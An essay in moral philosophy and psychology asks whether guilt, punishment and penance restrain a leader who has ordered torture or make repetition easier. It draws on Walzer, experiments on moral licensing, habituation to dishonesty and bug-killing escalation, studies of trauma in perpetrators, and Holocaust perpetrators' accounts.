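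Researchers could run such a test with modest stakes. Each participant would promise to share some money with one player, then learn that keeping the promise would cost three other players much more. Most participants would presumably break it. The researchers could then randomly assign some of them to write about the people they had helped, others to write about how bad they felt, and the rest to describe their journey to the laboratory. Everyone would then make a promise to a new player and learn that keeping it would cost other players only a little. If purpose or suffering gives people a licence, those who wrote about it should break the second promise more often than those who wrote about their journey. The experiment would need many participants. Kuper and Bott calculate that detecting an effect of 0.18 with 80% probability takes at least 766, more than sixteen times as many as Sachdeva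 had in either experiment.

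## Does paying for a wrong end it or buy the next one?

A guilty leader may believe that his suffering makes up for the wrong he did. Once he thinks he has suffered enough, he may stop there or feel free to do wrong again. Walzer wanted him to be able to atone. He objects to Weber's hero losing his soul for good, because "we don't want to be ruled by men who have lost their souls." In his view, a politician who orders torture commits a definite crime and "must pay a determinate penalty", after which his hands are as clean as human hands can be.

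Walzer takes this idea from Catholic teaching. In a footnote he mentions Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop who thought killing in war was different from murder but suggested that soldiers with unclean hands might stay away from communion for three years. Walzer says this uncleanness is closer to impurity than to guilt. Still, other people set the penance, and it ends.

Walzer's main example is the terrorists in Camus's *The Just Assassins*, who accept execution for killing. They agree they are criminals but say nobody can reproach them. Walzer sees their execution as self-punishment more than punishment. He thinks it ends their guilt, and unlike Weber's suffering servant, they die happy. In a preface, Camus wrote that political action has limits and that anyone who must go beyond them should at least accept death. Walzer finds this extreme but thinks there is a sensible doctrine behind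 it.

The assassin in Camus's play is executed, so the play does not show what someone with newly clean hands would do next. Camus based his characters on real revolutionaries, not all of whom died after one killing. Walzer's milder comparison is with civil disobedience, in which people break a law openly for moral reasons and accept the punishment. The state has courts to punish a protester who breaks its law, but nobody punishes a leader who breaks a moral rule on its behalf. Walzer says that if somebody did, dirty hands would be no problem, because we would honour the leader for the good he did and punish him for the bad. But he can think of no authority that could do this, "short of the priest and the confessional".

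Punishing a leader who ordered torture might not make him more reluctant to order it again. British suffragettes went to prison for breaking windows, came out and broke more, and their supporters admired them for it. They thought the law was unjust, whereas the leader accepts the rule against torture. But he also thinks he had to break it, so he might come to see a prison sentence as they did, as part of doing his duty.

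### Punishing someone who ought to do it again

In *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'* (2013), the political philosopher Stephen de Wijze tries to justify the punishment that Walzer wanted. He argues that the usual reasons for punishing people don't fit. One reason is to stop them from doing the same thing again, but if the leader was right to order torture, de Wijze says, we would hope that he would do it again in the same situation. Another is to give people what they deserve, but a leader who did what he ought to have done seems to deserve praise. The philosopher Neil Levy concludes that nobody should punish people with dirty hands, although he agrees that they have done serious wrong.

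De Wijze offers three other reasons to punish the leader. Punishment lets the leader admit his wrong publicly, do penance and feel clean again, which de Wijze calls catharsis. It also recognises the evil the victim suffered. And it holds the leader responsible for his part in causing something terrible, which de Wijze thinks is appropriate even when someone did not intend the harm.

Of these, only catharsis is about changing the leader, and it changes how he feels. De Wijze doesn't claim that it would make the leader more reluctant to order torture, and wouldn't want it to when torture was justified. But leaders also order torture when it isn't justified. A severe penalty could deter them in doubtful cases and still leave them willing to act in clear ones. A leader who expected five years in prison might accept that to save a building full of people, but he would be less likely to accept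 it to act on a rumour.

Somebody would have to impose the penalty, and Walzer ends his article by saying that we can't punish a politician without getting our own hands dirty. De Wijze (2018), in *Punishing “Dirty Hands”*, points out that someone would then have to punish the punishers, and so on without end, a problem he does not solve. If this worry stops other people from punishing the leader, he is again left to decide for himself how much he should suffer.

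### How a penalty can make a wrong cheaper

If the leader can relieve his guilt afterward, he may find it easier to order torture. Suppose he expects to suffer 10 units of guilt if he gives the order and nobody punishes him. Now suppose he can do a penance that causes him 4 units of suffering but relieves 7 units of guilt. He then expects to suffer 7 units in total, 3 from guilt and 4 from the penance. A penalty that caused 12 units of suffering and relieved all his guilt would raise the total to 12. A penalty that relieves guilt makes him more reluctant only if it adds more suffering than it takes away.

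This assumes that he knows about the penalty before he gives the order. A surprise penalty cannot affect his first decision, but it can affect his second by removing guilt that might have held him back and by showing him what penalty to expect next time.

### What people do after a wrong

Most research on moral licensing begins with a good deed, but *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) also reviewed experiments that begin with a wrong. It combined 132 results from 14,443 people. Some of these people did something bad or believed they had. In a 1969 experiment by Carlsmith and Gross, people who thought they were giving someone painful electric shocks were more likely than others to volunteer afterwards for an environmental campaign. Other participants only remembered or imagined a wrong, and in many experiments the wrong was just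 refusing to help.

The table shows the average effects Ferguson and colleagues found. Some come from a separate analysis of 217 results from 31,242 people who had first done something good. Foot-in-the-door experiments begin with a small request, such as wearing a badge for a good cause, and follow it with a bigger one.

| First act | Second act | Compared with other people | Average effect (g) |
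|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | Did more of it | 0.25 |
| Good | Good, in foot-in-the-door experiments | Did more of it | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Good | Good, in other experiments | No reliable difference | 0.03 |
| Bad | Good | Did more of it | 0.27 |
| Bad | Bad | No reliable difference | 0.02 |

People who had done wrong went on to do more good, but no less wrong. If leaders behave the same way, one who has had a prisoner tortured might give money to a hospital and be as willing as before to order torture again. He would not be more willing, since Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. But that finding rests on only 18 results, and the 95% confidence interval allows for an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction.

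Even the increase in good deeds may not be real. When Ferguson and colleagues corrected for unpublished studies, the estimated effect fell from 0.27 to 0.12 with one method and to about zero with another. They warn that both methods can overcorrect when studies are small and their results vary widely, and they suggest treating 0.27 as an upper limit.

If people were doing good to make up for their wrongs, they should do more after worse ones. Most people think harming someone is worse than failing to help, but participants did about the same amount of good after each. This is a rough test, because the harms in these experiments were mild and Ferguson and colleagues could not measure how guilty anyone felt.

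What people think about during a penance may matter more than how long it lasts. Ferguson and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Cornelissen and colleagues in which people recalled something unethical they had done. Those who thought about abstract moral values gave away less money and cheated more than people who recalled something neutral, while those who thought about the immediate consequences of their actions behaved better. A leader might therefore learn more restraint from hearing the prisoner describe the torture than from spending a month reflecting on his own principles.

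### Knowing that amends will be possible

Researchers have to tell some people in advance that they can make up for a wrong to test whether this leads them to do more wrong. Gneezy, Imas and Madarász (2014) did so in *Conscience Accounting*, in experiments where people faced a temptation to behave unethically and then decided whether to give to charity. Those who had behaved unethically were more likely to give. *Conscience Accounting* attributes this to guilt that rises after a wrong and then fades. In an earlier version, Gneezy and colleagues reported that people were more likely to give when the chance came soon after the wrong.

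Participants who knew beforehand that they could donate later behaved more unethically than those who did not know. This fits the example with units of guilt, because people who expect to relieve their guilt later have less reason to avoid it now.

Cojoc and Stoian (2014), in *Dishonesty and charitable behavior*, found a similar result, with one odd difference. They asked 130 students to roll three dice in private, up to 80 times, and report what they rolled. A student who reported three fives won either $25 or $10, and the chance of the larger prize was 90% on the first roll and fell with each later one. Afterwards the students could give some of their winnings to the American Red Cross, which about half of them had known from the start. An honest student has about a 31% chance of rolling three fives in 80 tries, so the researchers could estimate how many students in each group had lied,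 though not which ones.

Cojoc and Stoian estimate that 49.7% of the students who knew about the donation cheated, compared with 31.7% of those who didn't. But the students who knew gave an average of $2 out of a $10 prize, while the others gave $4. If they had cheated because they planned to make up for it, they should have given more.

Cojoc and Stoian suggest that doing something wrong numbs a person's conscience, so that being stingy afterwards bothers him less. But honest students who knew about the donation also gave less than honest students who did not, which numbing cannot explain. Merely knowing they could give later may also have been enough to comfort some students. The evidence that more students cheated when they knew about the donation is fairly weak, since most tests gave p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

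The two teams agree that people behave worse when they know they can make amends later, but they disagree about whether wrongdoers then do so. One possible reason is that participants in Gneezy and colleagues' experiments knew the researchers could see their lies, whereas nobody could tell which of Cojoc and Stoian's students had cheated. Some of the liars who gave to charity may have done so to look better to the researchers. If so, a leader whose orders are secret may take comfort in the thought of making amends later but never make them.

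### Washing, pain and confession

Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist reported in 2006 that people could ease their consciences just by washing, which, unlike donating, costs nothing. In one of their experiments, participants recalled something unethical they had done, and some then cleaned their hands with an antiseptic wipe. The experimenters then asked everyone to help a graduate student by taking part in another study without pay. Of those who had cleaned their hands, 41% agreed, compared with 74% of the others.

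Other researchers have struggled to repeat these results. Fayard and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who cleaned their hands were no less willing to help. In 2014, Earp and colleagues repeated another of the original experiments, in which people who copied out a story about sabotaging a colleague had found cleaning products more desirable than people who copied out a story about helping one. They found no effect in larger samples from several countries. There is little reason to think a merely symbolic cleansing would change what a leader does.

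The evidence that pain relieves guilt is somewhat better. In a 2011 experiment by Bastian, Jetten and Fasoli, people who had written about rejecting or excluding someone held a hand in ice water for longer than people who had written about an ordinary encounter. They also felt less guilty afterwards than people who wrote about the same kind of wrong but put their hand in warm water. Inbar and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who recalled something they felt guilty about gave themselves stronger electric shocks than others did, and that the shocks reduced their guilt. Nelissen and Zeelenberg found in 2009 that guilty people punish themselves when they cannot compensate the person they wronged, and a leader cannot compensate a prisoner who has died.

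These studies support half of the worry about Weber's suffering servant. People seem able to relieve their guilt by suffering, and they can stop suffering when they have had enough. None of the researchers then gave participants a chance to repeat the wrong, so nobody knows whether those who had suffered would have been more willing to do so.

People can also adjust the penalty of confession by choosing how much to admit. In experiments that Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi published in 2014, people could earn more by exaggerating how many coin tosses they had predicted correctly, and later had a chance to confess. Many admitted to only some of their cheating, especially those who had cheated as much as they could. They expected others to find a partial confession more believable than no confession, and they were right. But they felt worse than people who confessed everything or nothing.

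A leader who has had twelve prisoners tortured may admit to one. On this evidence, the public might believe him, but he wouldn't feel much better. His lingering guilt might restrain him, though he would also have eleven other cases to hide, which could give him a reason to protect the interrogators who know about them.

### Fines at a day-care centre

In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of parents who collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, forcing a teacher to stay behind. For four weeks, they recorded how many parents were late. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, roughly $3, for parents at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose until it settled at about twice its earlier level. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but the number stayed at that level. There was no similar rise at the four centres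 that never introduced a fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. In the first, late parents used to feel that they were imposing on a teacher's kindness, but once the fine came in they felt they were buying extra childcare cheaply. The fine deterred them less than guilt had, and the guilt did not return when the fine was removed. In the second, parents hadn't known how the centre would respond to frequent lateness. They may have feared that it would refuse to keep their child, until they learned from the fine that the worst it would do was charge them 10 shekels.

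Paying a penalty for torture could end the practice or encourage more of it. If a court fined a leader a month's salary for ordering torture, he might feel that he had settled the matter. Future leaders, even those who had never felt guilty, would also learn how little they had to fear.

Later studies give mixed results. Holmås and colleagues reported in 2010 on a Norwegian system that let hospitals charge local authorities that were slow to find care for patients ready to leave. Patients stayed longer when hospitals used these charges, which fits what happened in Haifa. But in 2012 Haselhuhn and colleagues found that customers of a video-rental chain were more likely to return films on time after they had paid a late fee. Large fees had more effect than small ones, though both effects faded quickly.

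The video customers come closest to the leader in one respect, because the same people broke a rule, paid for it and could then break it again. They were more careful afterwards, at least for a while. But few people feel much guilt about returning a film late, so there was little for the fee to relieve. A leader who is horrified by what he has done feels a great deal of guilt, so a penalty would have to be much heavier to outweigh the relief it brings.

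### What onlookers learn from visible guilt

Walzer thinks a guilty leader sometimes needs to show his suffering in public because, like punishment, it reminds everyone that certain acts are wrong. Showing it may also lead people to trust him. In experiments that Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett published in 2016, participants judged people who had said whether they would kill one person to save several others. Participants trusted those who refused more than those who would kill, and gave those who refused more money in a game where the recipient could keep it or return some. Among people who would kill, participants thought better of those who found the decision hard than of those who found it easy.

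This resembles Williams's preference for reluctant politicians. But the experiments measured how much people trusted someone, not whether he deserved it. A speechwriter can also make a politician appear to have agonised over a decision he made quickly.

Onlookers can misread how a person decides even when he isn't trying to fool them. In an experiment described in *To know or not to know?* (2015), people who looked at the payoffs before choosing whether to cooperate seemed much more selfish to observers than they really were. One explanation the paper considers is that these people know others distrust them for looking, and cooperate to make up for it. A leader deciding whether to order torture might likewise seem cold for asking how many people are in the building and how reliable the informant is, though those questions could prevent needless torture. A visibly anguished colleague who asks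 neither question may seem more trustworthy.

If showing guilt makes people trust a leader more, that trust may be worth more to him than the discomfort of feeling guilty, which fits the results on observation and moral licensing. In that case, public remorse is hardly a penalty unless he also loses something he values.

### What separates a deterrent from a price

A penalty is most likely to license further rule-breaking when the leader sets it himself. The people in the ice-water experiment could stop when they liked, and in the experiments with charities each person decided how much to give. Someone who chooses his own penance has no reason to make it hurt more than the guilt it relieves. A court could impose a heavier penalty if it were willing to, but an outside authority can also set one too low, as the day-care centres did with their fines.

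It is harder to decide whether the leader should know the penalty in advance. A penalty he has never heard of can't deter him, yet the charity experiments suggest that people do more wrong when they know how to make amends. The difference is probably that giving to charity was voluntary and offered relief, whereas a prison sentence would be compulsory. Ideally, the leader would know that a court will judge him and can punish him severely, but not the exact sentence he would receive for an interrogation. Walzer's penalty can still be determinate if the judges set it after hearing what happened to the prisoner.

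A published price would also make it easier to turn torture into a policy, because officials could budget for a known charge on each interrogation. In a paper on American drone strikes, Jones and Parrish argue that a policy of routinely breaking a moral rule is different from a dirty-hands dilemma, in which an emergency forces someone to break one.

Removing a leader from power prevents him from giving the order again, whatever effect his guilt would have had. Walzer comes close to recommending this at the end of his article, where he suggests that politicians might tell fewer lies if we could "deny power and glory to the greatest liars". Basil's penance didn't remove the opportunity to repeat the act, because a soldier abstaining from communion could still fight in the next battle. Losing office would also deter many leaders more than a fine would, although a president with a month left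 to serve would lose little.

A country that removes leaders for ordering torture might lose one who was right to order it and replace him with someone who has fewer scruples. A leader who expects to lose his job if he admits to torture also has a strong reason to say nothing, or to insist that it wasn't torture. Citizens who want him to acknowledge his guilt would then have to offer him something in return, such as a shorter ban from office, and he could take that into account before he gave the order.

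## Does guilt survive repetition?

A leader who stays in office and escapes punishment has little besides his own guilt to hold him back, so the guilt has to last if it is to keep restraining him. Suppose he feels 10 units of guilt over the first prisoner he has tortured, and 30% less with each later order than with the one before. By the fifth order, he feels about 2.4 units. If the prospect of guilt made him insist on good evidence the first time, he may accept much weaker evidence by the fifth, although he can still truthfully say that he feels guilty.

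### How guilt might wear off

The simplest explanation would be habituation, in which a person responds less strongly to something each time he encounters it. *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro et al., 2016) cites earlier research in which people reacted less to unpleasant pictures each time they saw them. A leader who has habituated still thinks torture is wrong but is less troubled by it.

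Self-justification changes what a rule-breaker believes. Psychologists use the term cognitive dissonance for the discomfort people feel when they have acted against their beliefs. BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a textbook chapter, uses this idea to explain how people's actions can alter their attitudes. A leader who can't take back an order to torture someone can still decide that torture is not so terrible, which gives him less reason to feel guilty.

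The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that people judge themselves by the moral standards they grew up with, and that self-reproach usually stops them from violating those standards. He also thought they could switch off their self-reproach through a process he called moral disengagement, in which a person still accepts the rule but finds reasons why it does not condemn a particular act. Webber (2014) lists eight ways people do this in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*. The examples in the table are invented.

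| Device | What a leader who ordered torture might say |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "I was protecting the city." |
| Euphemistic language | "We used enhanced questioning." |
| Advantageous comparison | "The bombers have done far worse." |
| Displacement of responsibility | "The lawyers told me I could." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "The whole cabinet agreed." |
| Minimising the consequences | "He'll recover in a week." |
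| Dehumanisation | "These people are animals." |
| Blaming the victim | "He could have talked." |

In a 2005 study that Webber describes, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo compared guards who executed prisoners with counsellors and priests who supported the condemned, and with guards who had no contact with them. The executioners showed more moral disengagement. They may have learned it by carrying out executions, but guards who already thought this way may also have been more willing to take part.

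### Woodlice in a coffee grinder

*Killing Begets Killing* (2007), by Andy Martens and his colleagues, tested whether killing leads to more killing. Improbable Research's *Dr. Martens' Extermination Machine* (2012) quotes a description of the apparatus. Participants put insects into a tube that appeared to lead to the blades of a grinder. A hidden stopper kept the insects away from the blades, so none died, and scraps of paper made a sound like insects being ground up. The results suggested that people who had to put more insects into the machine at the start went on to put in more when they could choose.

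To check whether earlier participants had just got quicker at using the machine, Martens, Kosloff and Jackson ran an experiment in 2010, whose abstract appears in Lewis (2010), in *Crossing the Line*. Participants put one or five insects into the grinder and then continued at their own pace. Some believed they were killing the insects and others knew they were not. Starting with five led participants to put more insects in afterwards only if they believed the killing was real.

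Martens and Kosloff (2012) then followed the same people over two rounds in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*. Jarrett (2012) describes the procedure in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)*. Each of 50 students sat alone with 21 woodlice and had 12 seconds to put as many as they liked into the machine, one at a time. The researchers had warmed the woodlice with a hair dryer to make them move, so they were obviously alive. Students who believed they were killing the woodlice put in an average of 4.6 in the first round and 5.4 in the second. Those who knew the machine was harmless put in about 5.5 both times.

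These results look like fading reluctance, because the students who thought they were killing began more slowly than the others and then almost caught up. But habituation cannot fully explain the 2010 experiment. Among people who started with five insects, those who thought they had killed them then put in more than those who knew that nothing was dying. Losing their qualms could only have made them match the other group, so something must have given them a reason to kill. Martens and Kosloff suspect that people kill again partly to justify having killed before, though they also mention excitement and a feeling of power. They point out that nobody can undo a killing or make amends to the dead, which may leave justification as the easiest way to feel better.

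Webber used a similar method to study moral disengagement. When he presented the insects as less like humans, participants killed more of them in two experiments and felt less guilty in two. His analysis suggests this happened because they found it easier to justify the killing as moral. But he measured these justifications without manipulating them, so some participants may have justified the killing because they felt little guilt.

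Martens worked on all three tests of escalation, and no large independent replication seems to exist. The rise in 2012 was less than one woodlouse per person. Most people have no serious moral rule against killing woodlice, so few of these participants had broken a rule they would feel guilty about breaking. The experiments are better evidence that the urge to justify an act can lead people to repeat it than that guilt over a grave wrong disappears.

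### Lies about a jar of pennies

Garrett and colleagues looked for habituation directly, by measuring lies and brain activity together. They asked 55 people to advise a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, on how much money was in a glass jar of pennies. Depending on the block of 60 trials, exaggerating the amount would benefit the participant at the partner's expense, the partner at the participant's expense, or both. In another block, honesty paid best for both, which let the researchers estimate how much money each participant really thought was in the jars.

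Participants exaggerated more and more as the block went on when exaggerating benefited them, even though nobody told them how much they had earned and the researchers would pay them for only one randomly chosen trial. Their exaggeration did not increase when it cost them money.

The researchers also scanned the brains of 25 participants. Over time, a lie of the same size produced a smaller response in a region linked to emotion, mostly the amygdala. The more this response fell from one selfish lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. That fits habituation, but the amygdala responds to many emotions, so the participants may have become less afraid of exposure without becoming less guilty. In *Liar, Liar*, Makin reports a call for a larger study of other brain regions involved in emotion.

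Some evidence suggests that such feelings restrain people. Garrett and colleagues cite a study of students who took a drug that dampens bodily arousal. Those who responded to it were twice as likely to cheat in an exam as students who took a placebo. This is weaker evidence than an ordinary drug trial would give, because it counts only the students who responded to the drug, and they may have differed from the others to begin with.

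In a second experiment, 25 people could lie to benefit only themselves or only their partner, without affecting the other person's pay. At first they lied about equally in both cases, but their lies grew only when they themselves gained. A leader who orders torture to save other people might therefore be less likely to escalate than one who does it for himself. But a leader who stops a bombing campaign also helps his career. In the first experiment, lies that benefited both people also grew, and they were larger on average than lies that hurt the partner (£12.84 against £7.11). Helping others may have made it easier to lie for personal gain.

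Later researchers have found growing dishonesty in some experiments and not in others. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had 40 people report 90 private die rolls for money while remembering strings of letters. Honest reports would average 3.5. Their reports averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, a fall that just missed statistical significance. In another experiment, 46 people completed some blocks in which only one randomly chosen roll would count, as in Garrett and colleagues' study. Their lying did not reliably grow either. The memory task and other differences between the studies make it hard to say why.

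Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, thought that how researchers pay participants might affect how lying changes with repetition. They promised 38 students the winnings from one random round out of 20, and another 38 the total from all rounds. Lying became more common over time among students paid for one round, but rose and then fell among those paid for all 20. Wu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Effron and colleagues, who paid for every round and found that people cheated more at the last opportunity than when many rounds remained.

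In two further experiments, Wu and colleagues paid students for every round and varied their basic fee. Lying kept rising among students with little or no basic pay, but not among those with more. One analysis of the first of these experiments found no reliable difference between the groups' trends (p = 0.486), so the result is less certain than their other tests suggest. If it is right, people may stop lying because they have earned enough, even if lying no longer bothers them. A leader might likewise stop ordering torture because the bombings have ended, rather than because he feels guilty.

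An increase in the average can also hide what individuals are doing. Wu and colleagues counted how many people lied in each round, and that number can rise because new people start lying. *How often do you cheat?* found that some participants were honest in every task and others dishonest in every one. Garrett and colleagues handled this better by calculating a separate trend for each person.

*The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research* examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles and found signs that many studies were missing and that relatively few of the published results would replicate. Of the 61 articles with several results, 11 had results that looked too good to be true. This is a reason for caution about Garrett and colleagues' findings, though it does not show that they were wrong. Their link between brain responses and the next lie is also tentative because they scanned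 only 25 people.

### Small steps and sudden ones

If people need excuses to do wrong, starting small may be easier. In *The slippery slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to commit a serious wrong if they build up to it. In one version, according to Wu and colleagues, participants solved puzzles in three rounds with rising rewards, and more of them lied as the rewards grew. According to a summary by the Police Registration and Services Board in Victoria, Australia, Welsh and colleagues ran four experiments and expected gradual wrongdoing to lead to moral disengagement, because people justify small wrongs more easily than major ones. Ordóñez told UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school, that people think "No one got hurt" and then feel fine about doing something slightly worse.

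Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to act corruptly when the opportunity came suddenly than when they reached it in stages. Perhaps someone who takes one large bribe needs only one excuse, while someone who works up to it needs a new one at each step. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crimes and misdemeanors* calls the evidence for a slippery slope mixed.

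Walzer's politician goes straight from denouncing torture to ordering it, which Welsh and colleagues would expect him to find hard. His later decisions could be much more gradual. If he was 90% sure that the first prisoner knew where a bomb was, 85% will hardly seem different, and neither will 80% after that. He could reach 50% without any single decision feeling like a change. The change would be easier to see if he compared each case with the first one instead of the one before.

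### Distress that lasts

Many people who have killed suffer over it for years. The psychologist Rachel MacNair introduced the term "perpetration-induced traumatic stress" for trauma that comes from harming others. *Treating Traumatized Offenders and Veterans by Means of Narrative Exposure Therapy* describes her study of American veterans of the Vietnam War. Those who said they had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder than those who had not. The difference was large and remained after she accounted for how intense their combat had been. The same article notes that even professional torturers have reported symptoms of trauma.

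*Posttraumatic stress disorder according to DSM-5 and DSM-IV diagnostic criteria* describes interviews with 95 former fighters in Congo. Eighteen of them said the worst event of their lives was violence they had committed. Of these, 72% had PTSD, compared with 44% of those who named something they had witnessed or suffered. But this comparison picks out the fighters most troubled by their own violence. The other 77 may also have done terrible things and been less troubled by them.

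Distress can also come too late to restrain anyone. *Appetitive Aggression as a Resilience Factor against Trauma Disorders*, a study of German veterans of the Second World War, notes that soldiers generally develop symptoms of PTSD only after they return from the front. Nightmares that begin after the war, even if they last thirty years, cannot stop a soldier from harming people during it. Likewise, a head of government who first feels the full weight of his orders when he writes his memoirs feels it too late to change them.

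PTSD often involves fear and is not a measure of guilt. Even if the distress comes in time, it may push someone towards the wrong act. *The Role of Moral Suffering (Moral Distress and Moral Injury)* reports that police officers in one study ranked killing someone as the hardest of 60 experiences to cope with. In two other studies, officers said the most stressful experience would be making a mistake that caused a colleague's death. An officer might wait longer before firing for fear of killing a suspect, or fire sooner for fear of losing a colleague.

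Some people also come to enjoy violence. *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms* compared former child soldiers in northern Uganda with people whom rebels had never abducted. In both groups, the number of crimes a person had committed was the best predictor of how much he enjoyed violence. Repetition may have created the enjoyment, or people who enjoyed violence may have committed more crimes. *Relations among appetitive aggression, post-traumatic stress and motives for demobilization*, a study of former fighters in Colombia, found that those more attracted to violence had fewer PTSD symptoms, but only up to a certain level of severity, so a badly traumatised fighter could still be drawn to violence.

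MacNair's findings are good evidence that killing can keep distressing the people who do it. Researchers could test whether this distress makes people less willing to kill again by measuring it while they still have the power to kill, then seeing whether the more distressed need stronger reasons to do so.

### What an admission protects

A leader who openly calls his order torture, and calls it wrong, gives up several of the excuses in Bandura's list. He can no longer describe it as enhanced questioning. If he accepts responsibility, he can't pass it to his lawyers or the cabinet, and if he says he wronged the prisoner, he can hardly treat him as an animal. He also doesn't need to persuade himself that torture is acceptable, because he has already admitted that it isn't. His admission may therefore help him keep believing in the rule.

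Remembering a rule may not be enough to make people follow it. FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People* describes a failed attempt to repeat a well-known 2008 experiment on moral reminders. In 19 replications with 4,674 people, those who had a chance to cheat claimed to solve slightly more puzzles after a moral reminder than after a neutral one, but the difference could have been chance. Thinking about consequences may work better. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, Welsh and colleagues prevented cheating in one experiment by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they could cheat.

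The admission also leaves the leader free to say that he was protecting the city, that the bombers have done worse, and that the prisoner could have talked. These claims all support his belief that he had no choice, and his guilt gives him a strong motive to keep that belief.

If an inquiry later finds that the police would have discovered the bombs without torture, a leader who thinks torture is acceptable can treat this as an ordinary mistake. The guilty leader would have to accept that he did a terrible wrong for nothing, so he has a stronger motive to reject the finding. If he rejects it, he may trust the same weak evidence next time. He would still believe in the rule as firmly as before, but he would find exceptions to it more easily. He might instead accept the finding because he takes the wrong so seriously, and demand better evidence from then on. The experiments on insects and lying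 don't test this, because participants did not first admit that their act was wrong and then defend it as necessary.

Researchers could adapt the promise experiment suggested for moral licensing. Each participant would promise to protect one player's money, then learn that three others would probably lose a larger sum unless he took that player's money. The researchers would randomly divide the participants who took it into four groups. The first group would write about why taking the money wronged the player, the second about why it was necessary, the third about both, and the fourth about something unrelated. In later rounds, everyone would make the same promise to new players, while the chance that the three others would lose their money varied from 10% to 90%. A participant's threshold would be the lowest chance at which he took the money.

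If admitting a wrong restrains people, those who wrote only about the wrong should have higher thresholds than those who wrote about something unrelated. If dwelling on necessity makes people readier to act, those who wrote only about necessity should have lower thresholds than that same comparison group. The group that wrote about both is closest to Walzer's politician, and its threshold would show which influence was stronger. Asking everyone after each round how guilty they felt and how wrong they thought the act was would help distinguish habituation from self-justification. Habituation should reduce guilt but not how wrong people think the act is, whereas self-justification should reduce both.

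At the end, the researchers could reveal that the three players in the first round had never been in danger of losing their money, then ask participants whether the evidence had justified taking the money. If participants who had admitted the wrong defended the evidence more stubbornly than those who had written about something unrelated, the admission would have made them less willing to learn from a mistake.

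## Killers who described their work as a painful duty

Some of the people who carried out the Holocaust talked about how it felt. On 4 October 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told 92 of its officers in Posen, in occupied Poland, that most of them knew what it was like to see a hundred corpses lying together, or five hundred, or a thousand. He said that having gone through that and "remained decent", apart from some cases of human weakness, had made them hard. He called it a glorious page in their history that nobody would ever write.

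Himmler's idea of decency included honesty about property. He told the officers that they had a moral right, and a duty to their people, to kill the Jews, but no right to take even a watch or a cigarette from them. He also assured the officers that the killing had not harmed their character.

Himmler told his officers that the killing was dreadful to do but right, admitting distress while denying guilt. Walzer's politician, by contrast, says that torture was wrong even though he had to order it, and Lukács's killer must believe that murder is never permissible. An SS officer who agreed with Himmler could sleep badly for years without thinking that he had broken any rule.

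Two days later, Himmler explained to Nazi party leaders why the SS was killing children too. In the passage quoted in *Himmler Speech*, he said he did not feel he had a right to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge. He called this a "difficult decision", using the language of moral scruple to explain why he had more people killed.

### Pity turned inward

The political theorist Hannah Arendt reported on the trial of the SS officer Adolf Eichmann. In a passage from *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) reproduced by WIST, a collection of quotations, she says that the murderers' conscience was less of a problem for Himmler than the "animal pity" that normal people feel when they see someone suffer. She says his trick was to turn this pity towards the self. A murderer could then think about the horrible things he'd had to watch, and how heavily the task weighed on him, instead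 of the horrible things he had done to people.

If Arendt is right, distress can help a man go on killing, because the worse he feels, the more he seems to have sacrificed for his duty. This can work even if he feels no guilt. But she called the trick only "probably very effective", and the Posen speech came too late to explain most of the killing. The American historian Christopher Browning wrote in *One Day in Jozefow* (1991) that about 75 to 80 percent of Holocaust victims were already dead by mid-February 1943. The speech is better evidence of how Himmler wanted his officers to remember what they had done.

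Eichmann described his own distress much as Arendt would lead one to expect. Before his capture, he told his story in Argentina to Willem Sassen, a journalist who had served in the Waffen-SS. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers*, he recalls a doctor inviting him to look through a peephole at people being gassed in a bus. He refused, his knees buckling. He told his superior in Berlin that "this sort of thing can't go on". But he was objecting to the method of killing, and he went on to organise the deportation of Jews from across Europe. In the excerpt, he talks about his knees and his superior's reaction but says hardly anything about the people in the bus.

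### Józefów

Himmler's officers were committed Nazis, whereas about a quarter of the rank and file in Reserve Police Battalion 101 belonged to the Nazi party. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, and many had been dock workers, lorry drivers or salesmen. Browning based his study on interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s.

In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, received an order to round up the 1,800 Jews of the Polish village of Józefów. He was to send the young men to a labour camp and have the rest shot, about 1,500 women, children and old people. When the battalion reached the village at dawn on 13 July, he explained this to his men with tears in his eyes. He said he did not like the orders either, but that they came from above, and that it might help the men to remember that bombs were falling on women and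 children in Germany. Then he said any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others followed. Trapp then spent the day in the village, complaining bitterly and "weeping like a child", while insisting that orders were orders. Nobody recalled seeing him in the forest where his men were shooting. He later told his driver that if this were ever avenged on earth, "then have mercy on us Germans", which might have expressed guilt or only fear of revenge.

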